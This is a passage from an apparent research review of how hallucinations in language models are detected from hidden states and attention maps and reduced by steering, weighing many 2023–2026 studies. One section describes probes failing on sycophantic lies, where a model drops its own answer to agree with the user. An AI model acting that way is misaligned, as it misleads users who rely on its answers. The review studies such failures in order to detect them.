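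Noël's study of proofs contains the fullest comparison. The energy ratio, calibrated on 50 labelled proofs, reached an AUROC of 0.962. A linear probe trained on 363 labelled proofs reached 0.949, and a probe by Obeso and colleagues, which Noël lists as using millions of labels, reached 0.981. The probability the model assigned to the proof reached 0.979 without any spectral calculation. Combining it with the energy ratio raised the AUROC only slightly, to 0.988.

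The combination helped more when Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 attempts at each proof and the program had to pick one. A random choice was correct 22.4% of the time, the most probable attempt 29.8%, the attempt with the lowest energy ratio 34.2%, and the choice based on both measures 37.1%. Noël attributes this to the energy ratio penalising fluent but incoherent proofs. This result is the best evidence that a spectral measure contains information that token probabilities lack, but it comes from formal proofs, where Lean can check the chosen attempt anyway.

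For attention maps, training a probe on labels seems to matter more than the choice of spectrum. LLM-Check's attention score, which uses no labels, averaged an AUROC of 0.54 across Binkowski and colleagues' 18 combinations of model and question set. Training a probe on the same quantity, kept separate for each head, raised the average to 0.78. A probe on the largest eigenvalues of the raw attention maps averaged 0.79, and LapEigvals averaged 0.82. Labels and per-head detail together added about 0.24, while using the Laplacian instead of the raw maps added about 0.03.

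Rotating all of a model's hidden states together doesn't change their singular values, so it doesn't change the D-Score either. The score measures how widely the states spread but not which way they point, so it cannot use a direction that separates true statements from false ones. A trained probe can use such a direction, and so can HARP, because its classifier receives positions along particular directions. This may be why HARP does so much better than D-Score.

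The remaining alternative to HARP is a probe on the whole hidden state, which contains everything in HARP's projection. Such a probe could still do worse, because extra dimensions make it easier to fit chance patterns in the training data. Hu and colleagues found that 256 dimensions worked better than 1,024, which suggests that this happens. To resolve this, researchers would need to test whether adding the spectral measures to a probe trained on complete hidden states and token probabilities improves its AUROC on new questions.

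## Do internal detectors work beyond the data they were built on?

Probes usually keep some of their accuracy on questions that resemble their training data but lose most of it on a different kind of task. A probe's original score may also come partly from features that happen to accompany hallucinations in one test set, such as long answers or a particular prompt format. There are exceptions, and some of the more promising detectors use a second model to read the answer instead of examining the model that wrote it.

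### A rule that looks only at the task

RAGTruth, the test of faithfulness used for D-Score, has three kinds of task: answering questions from passages, summarising articles, and turning structured records into prose. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) used it to examine ReDeEP, a detector that weighs a model's use of the supplied document against its use of memory. On Llama-2-7B's outputs, ReDeEP's AUROC was 0.73 for the whole test set, but only 0.64 for questions, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for records.

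The overall figure is higher than the figure for any of the three tasks because the model hallucinates far more often on one of them. About 82% of its answers in the records task contained a hallucination, against about 35% in the other two. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore wrote a rule that flags every response to a record, regardless of its content. The rule catches 54% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 12% of the others, for an AUROC of 0.71. On the same test set, SAPLMA scored 0.70 and the two versions of ReDeEP scored 0.73 and 0.75.

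The records are in JSON, a data format full of brackets and labels, and a linear probe on the model's last layer recognised them perfectly. A detector can therefore raise its score by picking up the format. ReDeEP's weak results within each task suggest, but don't prove, that it does this.

The same study also tested detectors on new data. A logistic regression on hidden states reached 0.80 on RAGTruth, better than ReDeEP, but only 0.51 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. SAPLMA scored 0.55 there and ReDeEP 0.52. ReDeEP has no trained classifier, but it has settings to tune. On a third dataset, Dolly, its AUROC for Llama-3-8B was 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with those tuned on RAGTruth.

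### Word-overlap labels and answer length

To test a detector, researchers must first decide which answers are wrong. Many have used ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap designed for summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, then combines the fractions of the two texts that this sequence makes up into a score. Researchers usually count an answer that scores below 0.3 as a hallucination.

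Scoring answers by their word overlap with a reference answer can mislabel them. If the reference is "Paris" and a model replies "The capital of France is the city of Paris", only one of the nine words matches, so the reply scores 0.2 and counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "12 May 1820", the wrong answer "12 May 1910" scores 0.67 and counts as correct. This scoring penalises long answers, so a detector that responds to length will look better than it is.

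*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-evaluates several detectors using GPT-4o-mini to judge whether answers are correct. On 200 answers checked by people, the judge's agreement score with them was 0.72, and ROUGE-L's was 0.14. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so it exaggerates the gap. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with no examples in the prompt.

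| Detector | Model and questions | Word-overlap labels | AI judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Mistral, NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| EigenScore | Mistral, NQ-Open | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| EigenScore | Mistral, average of three sets | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| EigenScore | Llama, average of three sets | 0.763 | 0.686 |
| Semantic entropy | Mistral, average of three sets | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Semantic entropy | Llama, average of three sets | 0.751 | 0.760 |

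The paper reports the first drop as 45.9%, which is the difference divided by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. Semantic entropy held up best. The gap also narrowed when the prompt contained five example answers, probably because the examples led the models to write in the same format as the references. With those examples, EigenScore on Llama fell only from 0.761 to 0.747.

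Length remains a problem even with better labels. EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Used alone as a detector, the average length of several sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.75 and 0.69 for EigenScore. The spectral calculation therefore added almost nothing to a word count. Wrong answers in these datasets tend to be longer, so length is a usable clue there, but it would be a poor one when a user asks for a detailed explanation.

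### Negation

A probe may learn which words belong together instead of which statements are true. Such a probe would label both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports this kind of failure in probes on layers 4 to 10. They separated simple true and false statements almost perfectly, but their AUROC on negated versions was close to 0, which means they ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. Probes on the middle layers did not have this problem.

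The early and middle layers would have scored about equally on a test without negated sentences. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend checking every proposed truth detector against negation and other rules of logic.

### Hallucinations written to order

Like HaluEval, the test set in *A Single Direction of Truth* contains falsehoods that a model wrote on request. O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) had a GPT-4.1 model continue news articles with either a faithful sentence or an invented detail, then trained a probe on the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B as it read the results. The probe reached an F1 score of 0.99 on one news collection. F1 combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of flags that are right.

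The score was 0.75 on short stories, where another model, o4-mini, had written endings that contradicted the beginning, such as a bald character going for a haircut. If half the endings were contradictory, a detector that flagged every ending would score 0.67. The near-perfect result on news may partly reflect how a model writes when it is told to fabricate. But o4-mini was also told to write its contradictions, so the lower score on stories may only mean that logical contradictions are harder to detect.

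*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) compares model-written and human-written falsehoods more directly. Its method uses a sentence encoder, a separate program that turns a whole text into one vector, rather than the hidden states of the model that answered. It subtracts each question's vector from its answer's vector and averages the differences over known correct answers. A new answer is suspect if its difference vector points in a different direction from this average. The table shows the AUROC when the average direction comes from one dataset and the test answers from another.

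| Source of the direction | HaluEval questions | HaluEval dialogue | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval questions | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| HaluEval dialogue | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

The AUROC ranges from 0.68 to 0.99 within a dataset but averages 0.50 across datasets. The three directions are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of −0.07 between them, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

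The method did much better on 142 false answers that a person wrote about finance, medicine and law, such as the claim that FDIC stands for "Federal Department of Inflation Control". One direction, taken from HaluEval, reached 0.96 across the three subjects. Marín concludes that the benchmarks capture the style of models told to fabricate, while the human-written answers drift away from the topic in a way that geometric methods can detect in any subject.

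The data don't support this conclusion well. People also wrote the false answers in TruthfulQA, yet directions did not transfer to or from it. In the new set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced all the correct answers and a person wrote all the false ones. The direction may therefore separate human from model writing, as in the study of Lean proofs.

Marín also argues that geometry cannot detect a wrong detail in an otherwise plausible answer, such as the wrong limit for deposit insurance. A sentence encoder would probably place the right and wrong limits close together. But Marín's evidence is an AUROC of 0.478 on TruthfulQA for a different measure, the angle between question and answer. The directional method scored 0.76 on the same benchmark.

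### Different tasks, different directions

Hidden states from the answering model contain more information than a sentence encoder's output, but probes on them have a similar problem. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven question sets, using three models of up to 8 billion parameters. The probes transferred fairly well among sets of general-knowledge questions, but badly between those sets and biology or mathematics. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and pairs with more similar directions transferred better.

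A probe trained on six of the sets did not work well on the seventh, and neither did a larger classifier that could route each answer to one of 16 small networks. The researchers then looked for thresholds that would accept no more than 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task.

| Threshold method | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 52% |
| Standard calibration | 25% | 56% |
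| Calibration designed for several tasks | 9% | 24% |

These are averages over the held-out tasks. With standard calibration, the share of wrong answers accepted still reached 47% at the 80th percentile of cases. The strictest method kept that share to 23%, under the limit, but rejected about three quarters of the correct answers.

Other tests have had mixed results. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports that neither its own method nor a linear probe transferred robustly when trained on two datasets and tested on a third. In *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026), probes trained on TriviaQA scored 5 to 16 percentage points below probes trained on the target questions. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), however, probes trained on plain factual statements generally did better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, than probes trained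 on MMLU itself.

The best transfer result comes from *TriLens* (2026), which turns the hidden state at each layer into next-token probabilities and measures how spread out they are. Across four benchmarks, its AUROC averaged 0.907 when it was tested on the benchmark it was built on and 0.848 when it was tested on a different one, and no pair of benchmarks fell below 0.79. SAPLMA fell from 0.778 to 0.678 on the same data. The spread may transfer better than a direction in the hidden state because it has the same meaning in every task.

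Detectors can perform worse on a new model than on new questions. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) tested two versions of a detector for faulty reasoning steps. One kept an AUROC of at least 0.90 whichever model supplied its training data. The other scored about 0.94 on the model it was trained on and between 0.33 and 0.59 on others.

### Training on many kinds of falsehood

The failures don't rule out a general truth direction, because training on one subject might miss it. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the other four.

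The same probes almost completely failed (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. They also failed when the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, which made true statements go against what the user expected. A single linear probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so one direction can cover very different kinds of falsehood.

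Ying and colleagues also show that probes with perpendicular directions can still behave similarly. For example, two probes with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If the variance of the hidden states is 100 times as large along the first axis as along the second, both probes depend almost entirely on the first axis and rank answers in nearly the same way. Weighting the cosine by the variances gives (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or 0.98. Across pairs of datasets, this weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

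Azizian's and Marín's cosines are therefore weaker evidence than their transfer scores. The successful joint probe was trained on examples from every dataset in the test, including sycophantic lies. Azizian and colleagues likewise found that a probe trained on all seven of their datasets performed nearly as well as the specialised ones. Both studies suggest that training on varied data helps probes detect the kinds of error in that data, but neither gives much reason to expect them to detect other kinds.

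### Confident errors that a model repeats

A model that has learned something false, or that relies on a misleading pattern, may give its wrong answer a high probability and repeat it in every sample, so methods based on uncertainty can't detect the error. Semantic entropy can then do worse than guessing, because it gives unanimous wrong answers the lowest possible score. If all the wrong answers and 80% of the correct ones are unanimous, the wrong answers tie with that 80% and score below the rest, so the AUROC is half of 80%, or 0.40.

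In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the problem using four models of 7 to 14 billion weights and two sets of questions. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer and 15 random samples all had the same meaning. The table gives the range of AUROCs.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
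| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, tested on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, tested on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The performance of probes dropped less, so the hidden states seem to contain some information that the samples lack. But self-consistent errors may make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models get larger. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion weights, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

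Misleading patterns in a language model's training data are one reason detectors fail. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) created 20,000 fictional people with attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute; otherwise it was random. At a high ρ, a model asked about an unfamiliar person whose surname ends in "-kov" might confidently name a Russian birthplace. As ρ rose to 0.9, perplexity, entropy, attention scores and linear probes all became much worse at detecting hallucinations, both in small models trained from scratch and in a 1.7-billion-parameter model given further training.

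The researchers could not control such patterns in existing models, so they estimated them from Wikipedia. For each SimpleQA question, they divided the number of articles that mention both the question's subject and the model's answer by the number that mention either. If 30 articles mention both and 120 mention at least one, the overlap is 0.25. They then sorted the answers into five groups by overlap. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, every detector got worse as the overlap rose, and most were barely better than chance in the highest group. Overlap is a rough measure of these patterns, because a subject and its correct answer also often appear together, so the experiment with fictional people is better evidence that the patterns cause the problem.

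Wang and colleagues also prove that, for a simplified learner, using such patterns is part of generalising well. If a learner memorised each example separately, unfamiliar cases would be easy to detect, but its predictions about them would be almost useless. Better calibration is therefore unlikely to remove all confident errors.

### Reading another model's answer

A different model may not make the same mistake. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the first model's answer, trained a probe on the second model's hidden states, and combined its score with that of a probe trained on the first model's. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93 when the training and test questions came from the same set.

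Much of the gain may come from the second model's greater knowledge. When Qwen2.5-72B processed answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the best combination used none of the smaller model's hidden states. Second models with 3 billion parameters raised AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02.

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) uses the hidden states of an observer model instead of those of the model that wrote the response. The observer reads a document, a question and the finished response. A logistic regression, trained on 15,090 labelled responses from RAGTruth, then predicts whether the response is unsupported from the observer's middle-layer hidden states, averaged over the response. Across four observers, AUROC on the test set ranged from 0.879 to 0.894. Asking the same observers directly whether the response was unsupported gave an AUROC of only 0.42 to 0.73, though a better prompt might have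 narrowed the gap.

The earlier objections apply less to this probe than to ReDeEP. Within tasks, its AUROC was 0.86 to 0.88 for records, 0.86 to 0.87 for questions and 0.77 to 0.84 for summaries. Response length alone gave an AUROC of 0.66, but comparing responses of similar length lowered the best probe's AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.881. The responses came from six models, and leaving one of them out of training changed the result by at most about 0.02.

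The probes transferred unevenly to new data. On HaluEval, they scored 0.84 to 0.94 for questions, 0.68 to 0.80 for dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries, although RAGTruth included summaries. The default threshold also worked poorly (F1 of about 0.40) for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two models that hallucinated in only about 10% of responses. All six models date from 2023. Newer models that hallucinate less would need a new threshold, and even then a larger share of the flags might be false alarms.

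None of these studies examined the hidden states of a frontier model. The largest models they probed have about 70 billion weights. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5 only through an API, which returns text but gives no access to the model itself, so they could only ask it to state its confidence and compare ten of its answers. Both its stated confidence and the consistency of its answers rose with the Wikipedia overlap.

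Outsiders who lack a model's weights cannot train a probe on its hidden states, compute the spectrum of its attention maps, or check a developer's claims about either. Developers can run such tests on their own models, as Anthropic did when it examined Mythos 5's description of a missing image. Outsiders can still use an observer model, which needs only the text. The best grounding probe had an AUROC of 0.81 on GPT-4's responses, but it cannot show whether GPT-4's own hidden states contained any sign of the error.

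## Can changing hidden states during generation make answers more truthful?

Steering, which changes a model's hidden states while it writes, has made small open models noticeably more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On other tests the gains are often much smaller, and sometimes scores fall. Several methods from 2026 try to limit the harm by changing fewer numbers or by acting only when a detector flags a problem.

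### Shifting attention heads towards the truth

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, began with a gap between what LLaMA-7B seemed to represent and what it wrote. Probes on its internal states identified true answers to TruthfulQA questions about 40 percentage points more often than the model produced them. Part of that gap comes from the comparison itself, because a probe choosing between true and false would be right half the time by guessing, while a model writing its own answer has no such 50% baseline.

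They trained one probe on the output of each attention head, using 5,918 question-answer pairs labelled true or false. Many heads carried almost no information, but the best probe was right 83.3% of the time. They then selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted each one's output at every token:

x_next = x + Σ Q_h (a_h + α σ_h θ_h)

- x is the hidden state entering the attention step, and x_next is the hidden state leaving it.
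- a_h is the ordinary output of head h, and Q_h is the matrix that converts it to the size of the hidden state.
- θ_h is a direction of length 1 that points from the head's average output on false answers to its average on true ones. It is zero for heads outside the chosen 48.
- σ_h is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction.
- α is the strength, which they set to 15 for LLaMA-7B.

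In the two-dimensional example from the start, the direction from hallucinated to correct states is (0.71, −0.71), and the standard deviation along it is 0.71. A strength of 2 therefore adds (1, −1) to every state. This moves the hallucinated state (1, 2) to the correct state (2, 1), but it also moves the state that was already at (2, 1) to (3, 0), where none of the examples lay. Because the shift is the same for every token, developers can store it in the model's weights.

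The table shows TruthfulQA results in percent, without and with the intervention. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The benchmark's main score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so dividing the score by the share of true answers gives the share of informative ones.

| | True answers | Informative answers (implied) | True × informative | Multiple choice |
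|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 → 49.1 | 97 → 89 | 30.5 → 43.5 | 25.7 → 25.9 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 → 66.6 | 99 → 98 | 32.5 → 65.1 | 27.8 → 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6 | 93 → 84 | 51.5 → 74.0 | 33.3 → 38.9 |

The shift made Vicuna much more truthful but less informative. When Li and colleagues strengthened the shift on LLaMA-7B, the model replied "I have no comment" more often, and its combined score for truthfulness and informativeness rose and then fell. Abstaining is often right, but a fixed shift does not select the questions on which the model should abstain.

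The intervention also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Vicuna's average loss on web pages rose from 2.63 to 3.36, roughly doubling its perplexity. On LLaMA-7B, the simpler method of putting example questions and answers in the prompt gave a combined score of 49.5, compared with 43.5 for the intervention. Using both gave 51.4.

Shifting LLaMA-7B's hidden states along the difference between the two averages worked better than shifting them along the probe's own weights, the direction trained to tell true from false. The combined scores were 42.3 and 34.8, compared with 31.2 for a random direction and 30.5 for the unmodified model. The choice of direction therefore matters, but a direction fitted for detection may not be the best one for steering.

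Li and colleagues also applied the TruthfulQA directions to other question sets. On TriviaQA, the model chose the right answer over a plausible false one 91.1% of the time, up from 89.6%, but it did not have to write an answer. *Hallucinations as Orthogonal Noise* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that with the same method, Llama-3-8B's TriviaQA accuracy fell from 56.6% to 48.4% when it had to write the answer itself. On multi-step questions answered from memory with written reasoning, its accuracy fell from 14.6% to 4.2%. Llama-3-70B lost much less, about one point on TriviaQA.

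### Keeping the directions that vary with true answers

Spectral editing of activations (SEA), which Yifu Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes parts of the hidden state instead of adding a fixed vector. It needs neutral hidden states and states from truthful and false examples. It computes two cross-covariance matrices, which measure how the neutral states vary together with the truthful states and with the false states, and takes the singular vectors of each. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026), which adapts SEA to make models attend to chosen parts of a prompt, keeps the directions with the largest singular values for the positive examples and those with the smallest for the negative ones.

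Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, the first varying only across truthful examples and the second only across false ones. Along the first axis, the positive matrix then has a large singular value and the negative matrix has a singular value of zero. Both criteria select that axis, so the edit turns the state (3, 2) into (3, 0). Real directions rarely separate this clearly, and one that varies strongly across both kinds of example meets the first criterion but fails the second.

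*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) later compared SEA with other methods, and SEA performed poorly. On Gemma-2-9B, SEA's combined TruthfulQA score was 79.7, compared with 79.5 without steering. Simply adding the difference between average states gave 84.8. Xenos and colleagues were testing SEA as a rival to their own method and may not have found its best configuration.

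This method is also spectral. It starts with the difference between the average hidden states of the target examples and the other examples, then keeps only the part that lies along directions in which the target examples vary more. This is meant to discard incidental features such as topic or length. In a test on other concepts, about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. Steering with the unfiltered difference then lost 46% of its score, while steering with the filtered difference lost 12%.

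On TruthfulQA, the filtered version raised the combined score from 79.5 to 92.2 for Gemma and from 51.8 to 80.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. These are large gains in free text. An instruction in the prompt raised Llama's score only to 58.7. But Xenos and colleagues tuned the settings by cross-validation on the evaluation prompts and chose the strength with the highest score. TruthfulQA was also their only test of truthfulness, so the result doesn't show what happens when someone asks a model for a birthday it never learned.

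### Does hallucination lie along one direction?

Adding one vector to a component can work well only if a single direction controls most of what that component contributes to the error. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five models with 7 to 14 billion weights, using the hardest POPE questions. These ask about objects that are missing from the picture but often appear alongside the things in it.

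To find the components involved in hallucination, Liu and colleagues first added enough noise to the picture's representation to reduce accuracy to chance. They then restored one attention or feed-forward block at a time to its original output and measured the effect on the answer. In each model, between 6 and 30 blocks had a larger effect when the model hallucinated than when it answered correctly. They call these blocks the hallucination pathway.

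For each block in the pathway, they collected its outputs on hallucinated answers, subtracted its average output on correct ones, and computed the singular values of the result. The leading direction's share of the variance is its squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. With singular values of 3, 2 and 1, the share would be 9/14, or 64%. Across the five models, the average share ranged from 45% to 69%, and covering 90% of the variance took 8 to 32 directions.

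They then compared two interventions. Inference-time intervention used a separate direction for each chosen attention head. The other method multiplied the whole output of the hallucination blocks by a number below 1, which weakens every direction at once. The last two columns show the change in the hallucination rate, in percentage points, on 400 questions not used for tuning.

| | Leading direction's share of variance | Inference-time intervention | Scaling whole blocks |
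|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63% | −1.5 | −4.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 45% | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 56% | −7.0 | −14.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69% | −11.0 | −10.0 |
| InternVL3-14B | 64% | −0.5 | −6.5 |

Scaling worked better in four of the five models, with an average reduction of 7.4 points compared with 4.1. A third method, which removed the direction between the average hallucinated and correct states, did not reduce hallucination in any of the three models tested. Scaling randomly chosen blocks slightly increased it.

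Liu and colleagues conclude that the hallucination signal has several dimensions, and that the leading direction's share of the variance limits what a single-direction edit can achieve. The first claim is plausible, but the variance figures are weak evidence for it because they reflect every difference among the hallucinated cases, including differences in what the pictures show. For this reason, Liu and colleagues decline to interpret the same measurement for blocks that support correct answers.

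The second claim doesn't follow either. In the two-dimensional example, the direction that separated correct from hallucinated states accounted for only a tenth of the variance, yet moving a state along it turned one kind into the other. The proposed limit also fits the table poorly. InternVL3-14B and Qwen3-VL-8B have almost the same variance share, but the single-direction method achieved 8% of the effect of scaling in the first and 34% in the second.

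The comparison of interventions is better evidence, though the interventions differ in more than the number of directions. Inference-time intervention changed attention heads selected from the whole model, while scaling changed whole attention and feed-forward blocks. At most, the results show that fixed directions found with these methods were usually too crude. They are compatible with the finding by Ying and colleagues that one probe can detect many kinds of falsehood, since a direction can help detect an error without controlling all the computation that produced it.

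A lower hallucination rate on POPE may also just mean that a model answers "no" more often. On InternVL3-8B, inference-time intervention cut the rate of false reports of absent objects by 11 percentage points but lowered overall accuracy by 1 percentage point. If half of the 400 questions were about objects in the picture, the model made 22 fewer false reports but missed 26 more real objects. That change would not clearly help a blind person who relied on the model to describe a street.

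### Cancelling "noise" in fifty numbers

*Adaptive Activation Cancellation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) treats hallucination as interference mixed into the hidden state, by analogy with the noise that noise-cancelling headphones remove. The method trains a probe on each layer and chooses the layer where the probe works best, which for LLaMA 3-8B is layer 15 of 32, with an AUROC of 0.90. It then picks the 50 numbers in the hidden state whose probe weights point most strongly towards hallucination. For each number, it records a normal upper level b, the 80th percentile of that number's values on correct answers.

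During generation, the probe gives each hidden state a score c between 0 and 1. If c is above 0.45, the method reduces whatever exceeds the normal level:

h′ = h − 0.9 × c × max(h − b, 0)

If a value is 3, its normal level is 1 and the probe score is 0.8, the new value is 3 − 0.9 × 0.8 × (3 − 1) = 1.56. Values below their normal level don't change, and neither do the other 4,046 numbers in the hidden state.

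The analogy with headphones is loose, as Yocam and colleagues acknowledge. Headphones use a microphone to measure the outside noise separately, whereas this method has to estimate the noise from the same hidden state it is meant to clean. They also tried a spectral version, which takes a Fourier transform across the selected numbers and removes the strongest frequencies. But the order of the numbers in a hidden state is arbitrary. If we shuffled them and rearranged the weights to match, the model would behave identically but the frequencies would change. The spectral version did not improve accuracy for any of the three models.

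The table shows the main test of the live method, on 100 TruthfulQA questions with LLaMA 3-8B.

| Score | Without | With | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best true option ranked first (MC1) | 0.29 | 0.33 | +0.04 |
| Probability on true options (MC2) | 0.4306 | 0.4335 | +0.003 |
| Word overlap of written answers with the reference | 0.2156 | 0.2183 | +0.003 |
| Exact matches | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest gain was four questions. Even if the method corrected four answers and spoiled none, chance would produce a split that uneven about one time in eight. On the two smaller models, OPT-125M and Phi-3-mini, all three non-zero scores fell slightly. Yocam and colleagues discounted those results because the models started near chance on MC1, but Phi-3-mini started at 0.29, the same as LLaMA. DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of early and late layers, gained 0.08 on LLaMA in the same comparison.

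The paper also reports that the method improved "downstream accuracy" on all three models. For LLaMA, it rose from 81.3% to 82.0%, or one item in 150. This appears to measure how well the probe classifies answers, not how often the model answers correctly.

The evidence that the method does no harm is also thin. Perplexity on 80 Wikipedia sentences was identical to four figures, and LLaMA's accuracy on 100 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed at 42%. The unchanged perplexity suggests that the method hardly acted on those sentences. A good gate should leave ordinary text alone, but this test doesn't show how much damage the method does when it acts.

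One result suggests that the gate is not very selective. During generation, the method lowered the probe's hallucination score by 0.050 on hallucinated answers and by 0.037 on correct ones, a ratio of 1.35. The ratio of 5.94 in the paper's abstract comes from a separate comparison that seems to use stored hidden states instead of live generation.

### Damping what is perpendicular to the context

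Zhao and colleagues start from a different theory, in which hallucinations arise when attention heads add information perpendicular to the context. Their method, Dynamic Contextual Orthogonalization, needs no labelled examples of true and false answers. It works in four steps at each of the chosen middle and late layers:

1. Take the hidden state entering the layer and scale it to length 1. This vector, c, represents the context.
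2. Split each head's output into a part along c and a part perpendicular to it.
3. Compute ρ, the length of the perpendicular part divided by the length of the whole output. Then compute z, the number of standard deviations by which the head's ρ exceeds the average for the layer.
4. Multiply the perpendicular part by λ = 1/(1 + e^(β(z − τ))), where τ sets the tolerance and β the sharpness of the cut-off. Leave the part along c unchanged.

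If c is (1, 0) and a head's output is (0.6, 0.8), then ρ is 0.8. If ρ averages 0.7 across the layer's heads, with a standard deviation of 0.05, then z is 2. With τ = 1 and β = 2, λ is 0.12, and the output becomes (0.6, 0.10).

This picture works less well in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where almost any two unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular. For random vectors, ρ would typically be about 0.9999. Head outputs are not random, but a head that retrieves a fact missing from the hidden state must add something new, and much of that is likely to be perpendicular to what is already there. Since ρ can't exceed 1, if most heads are close to that limit, none can be far above the average, and the outliers will be heads that mostly repeat the context. Zhao and colleagues illustrate their theory with a schematic distribution in which hallucinating heads form the upper tail, but the schematic is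 not evidence that real heads behave this way.

The theory could be wrong and the method still useful. The table gives scores in percent without and with it.

| Test | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 78.3 → 81.4 | 84.4 → 90.3 |
| Questions with a passage (NQ-Open) | 69.7 → 75.0 | 71.1 → 79.5 |
| The same kind of questions from memory | 29.0 → 30.9 | 40.1 → 43.6 |
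| Questions with an altered passage (NQ-Swap) | 60.6 → 63.0 | 76.1 → 75.3 |
| Multi-step questions with passages and written reasoning (MuSiQue) | 69.8 → 69.0 | 74.4 → 74.3 |
| TruthfulQA, best true option first | 39.4 → 40.4 | 49.6 → 48.2 |

The method helped substantially on questions that came with a passage, and it also helped when models answered from memory. The gains were somewhat smaller on IFEval, which checks whether models follow instructions, such as a word limit, that have little to do with truth.

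NQ-Swap is the most direct test of the theory. It replaces the answer in a passage with a different one, so a model has to follow the passage rather than its own memory. Zhao and colleagues use a similar case, a story about a phone made by "Banana Inc.", to show how the method should work. Yet the method slightly lowered the larger model's NQ-Swap score. Context-aware decoding, which adjusts the logits, reached 84.7%.

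Zhao and colleagues set τ and β separately for different kinds of task, with stricter settings for NQ-Swap and looser ones for multi-step reasoning. A chatbot receives both kinds of question, so it would need either one compromise setting or a way to recognise the task. The published scores are therefore probably better than a user would get.

### Correcting only when the hidden state looks unusual

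Intervening at every token creates many chances to spoil an answer that was already right. Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as an Anomaly*, try to avoid this with PCNET, a detector used to decide when to intervene. It compresses the model's final hidden state to 128 numbers and passes them to a probabilistic circuit, which is a network of sums and products. The circuit calculates how common such a state is among correct answers, and rarer states get higher anomaly scores.

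In practice, PCNET is a supervised classifier, so it is less like a general anomaly detector than this suggests. Its training set contains 250 correct and 250 hallucinated examples, and training explicitly pushes the hallucinated ones towards high scores. It therefore has the same risk of learning whatever happens to distinguish the two groups.

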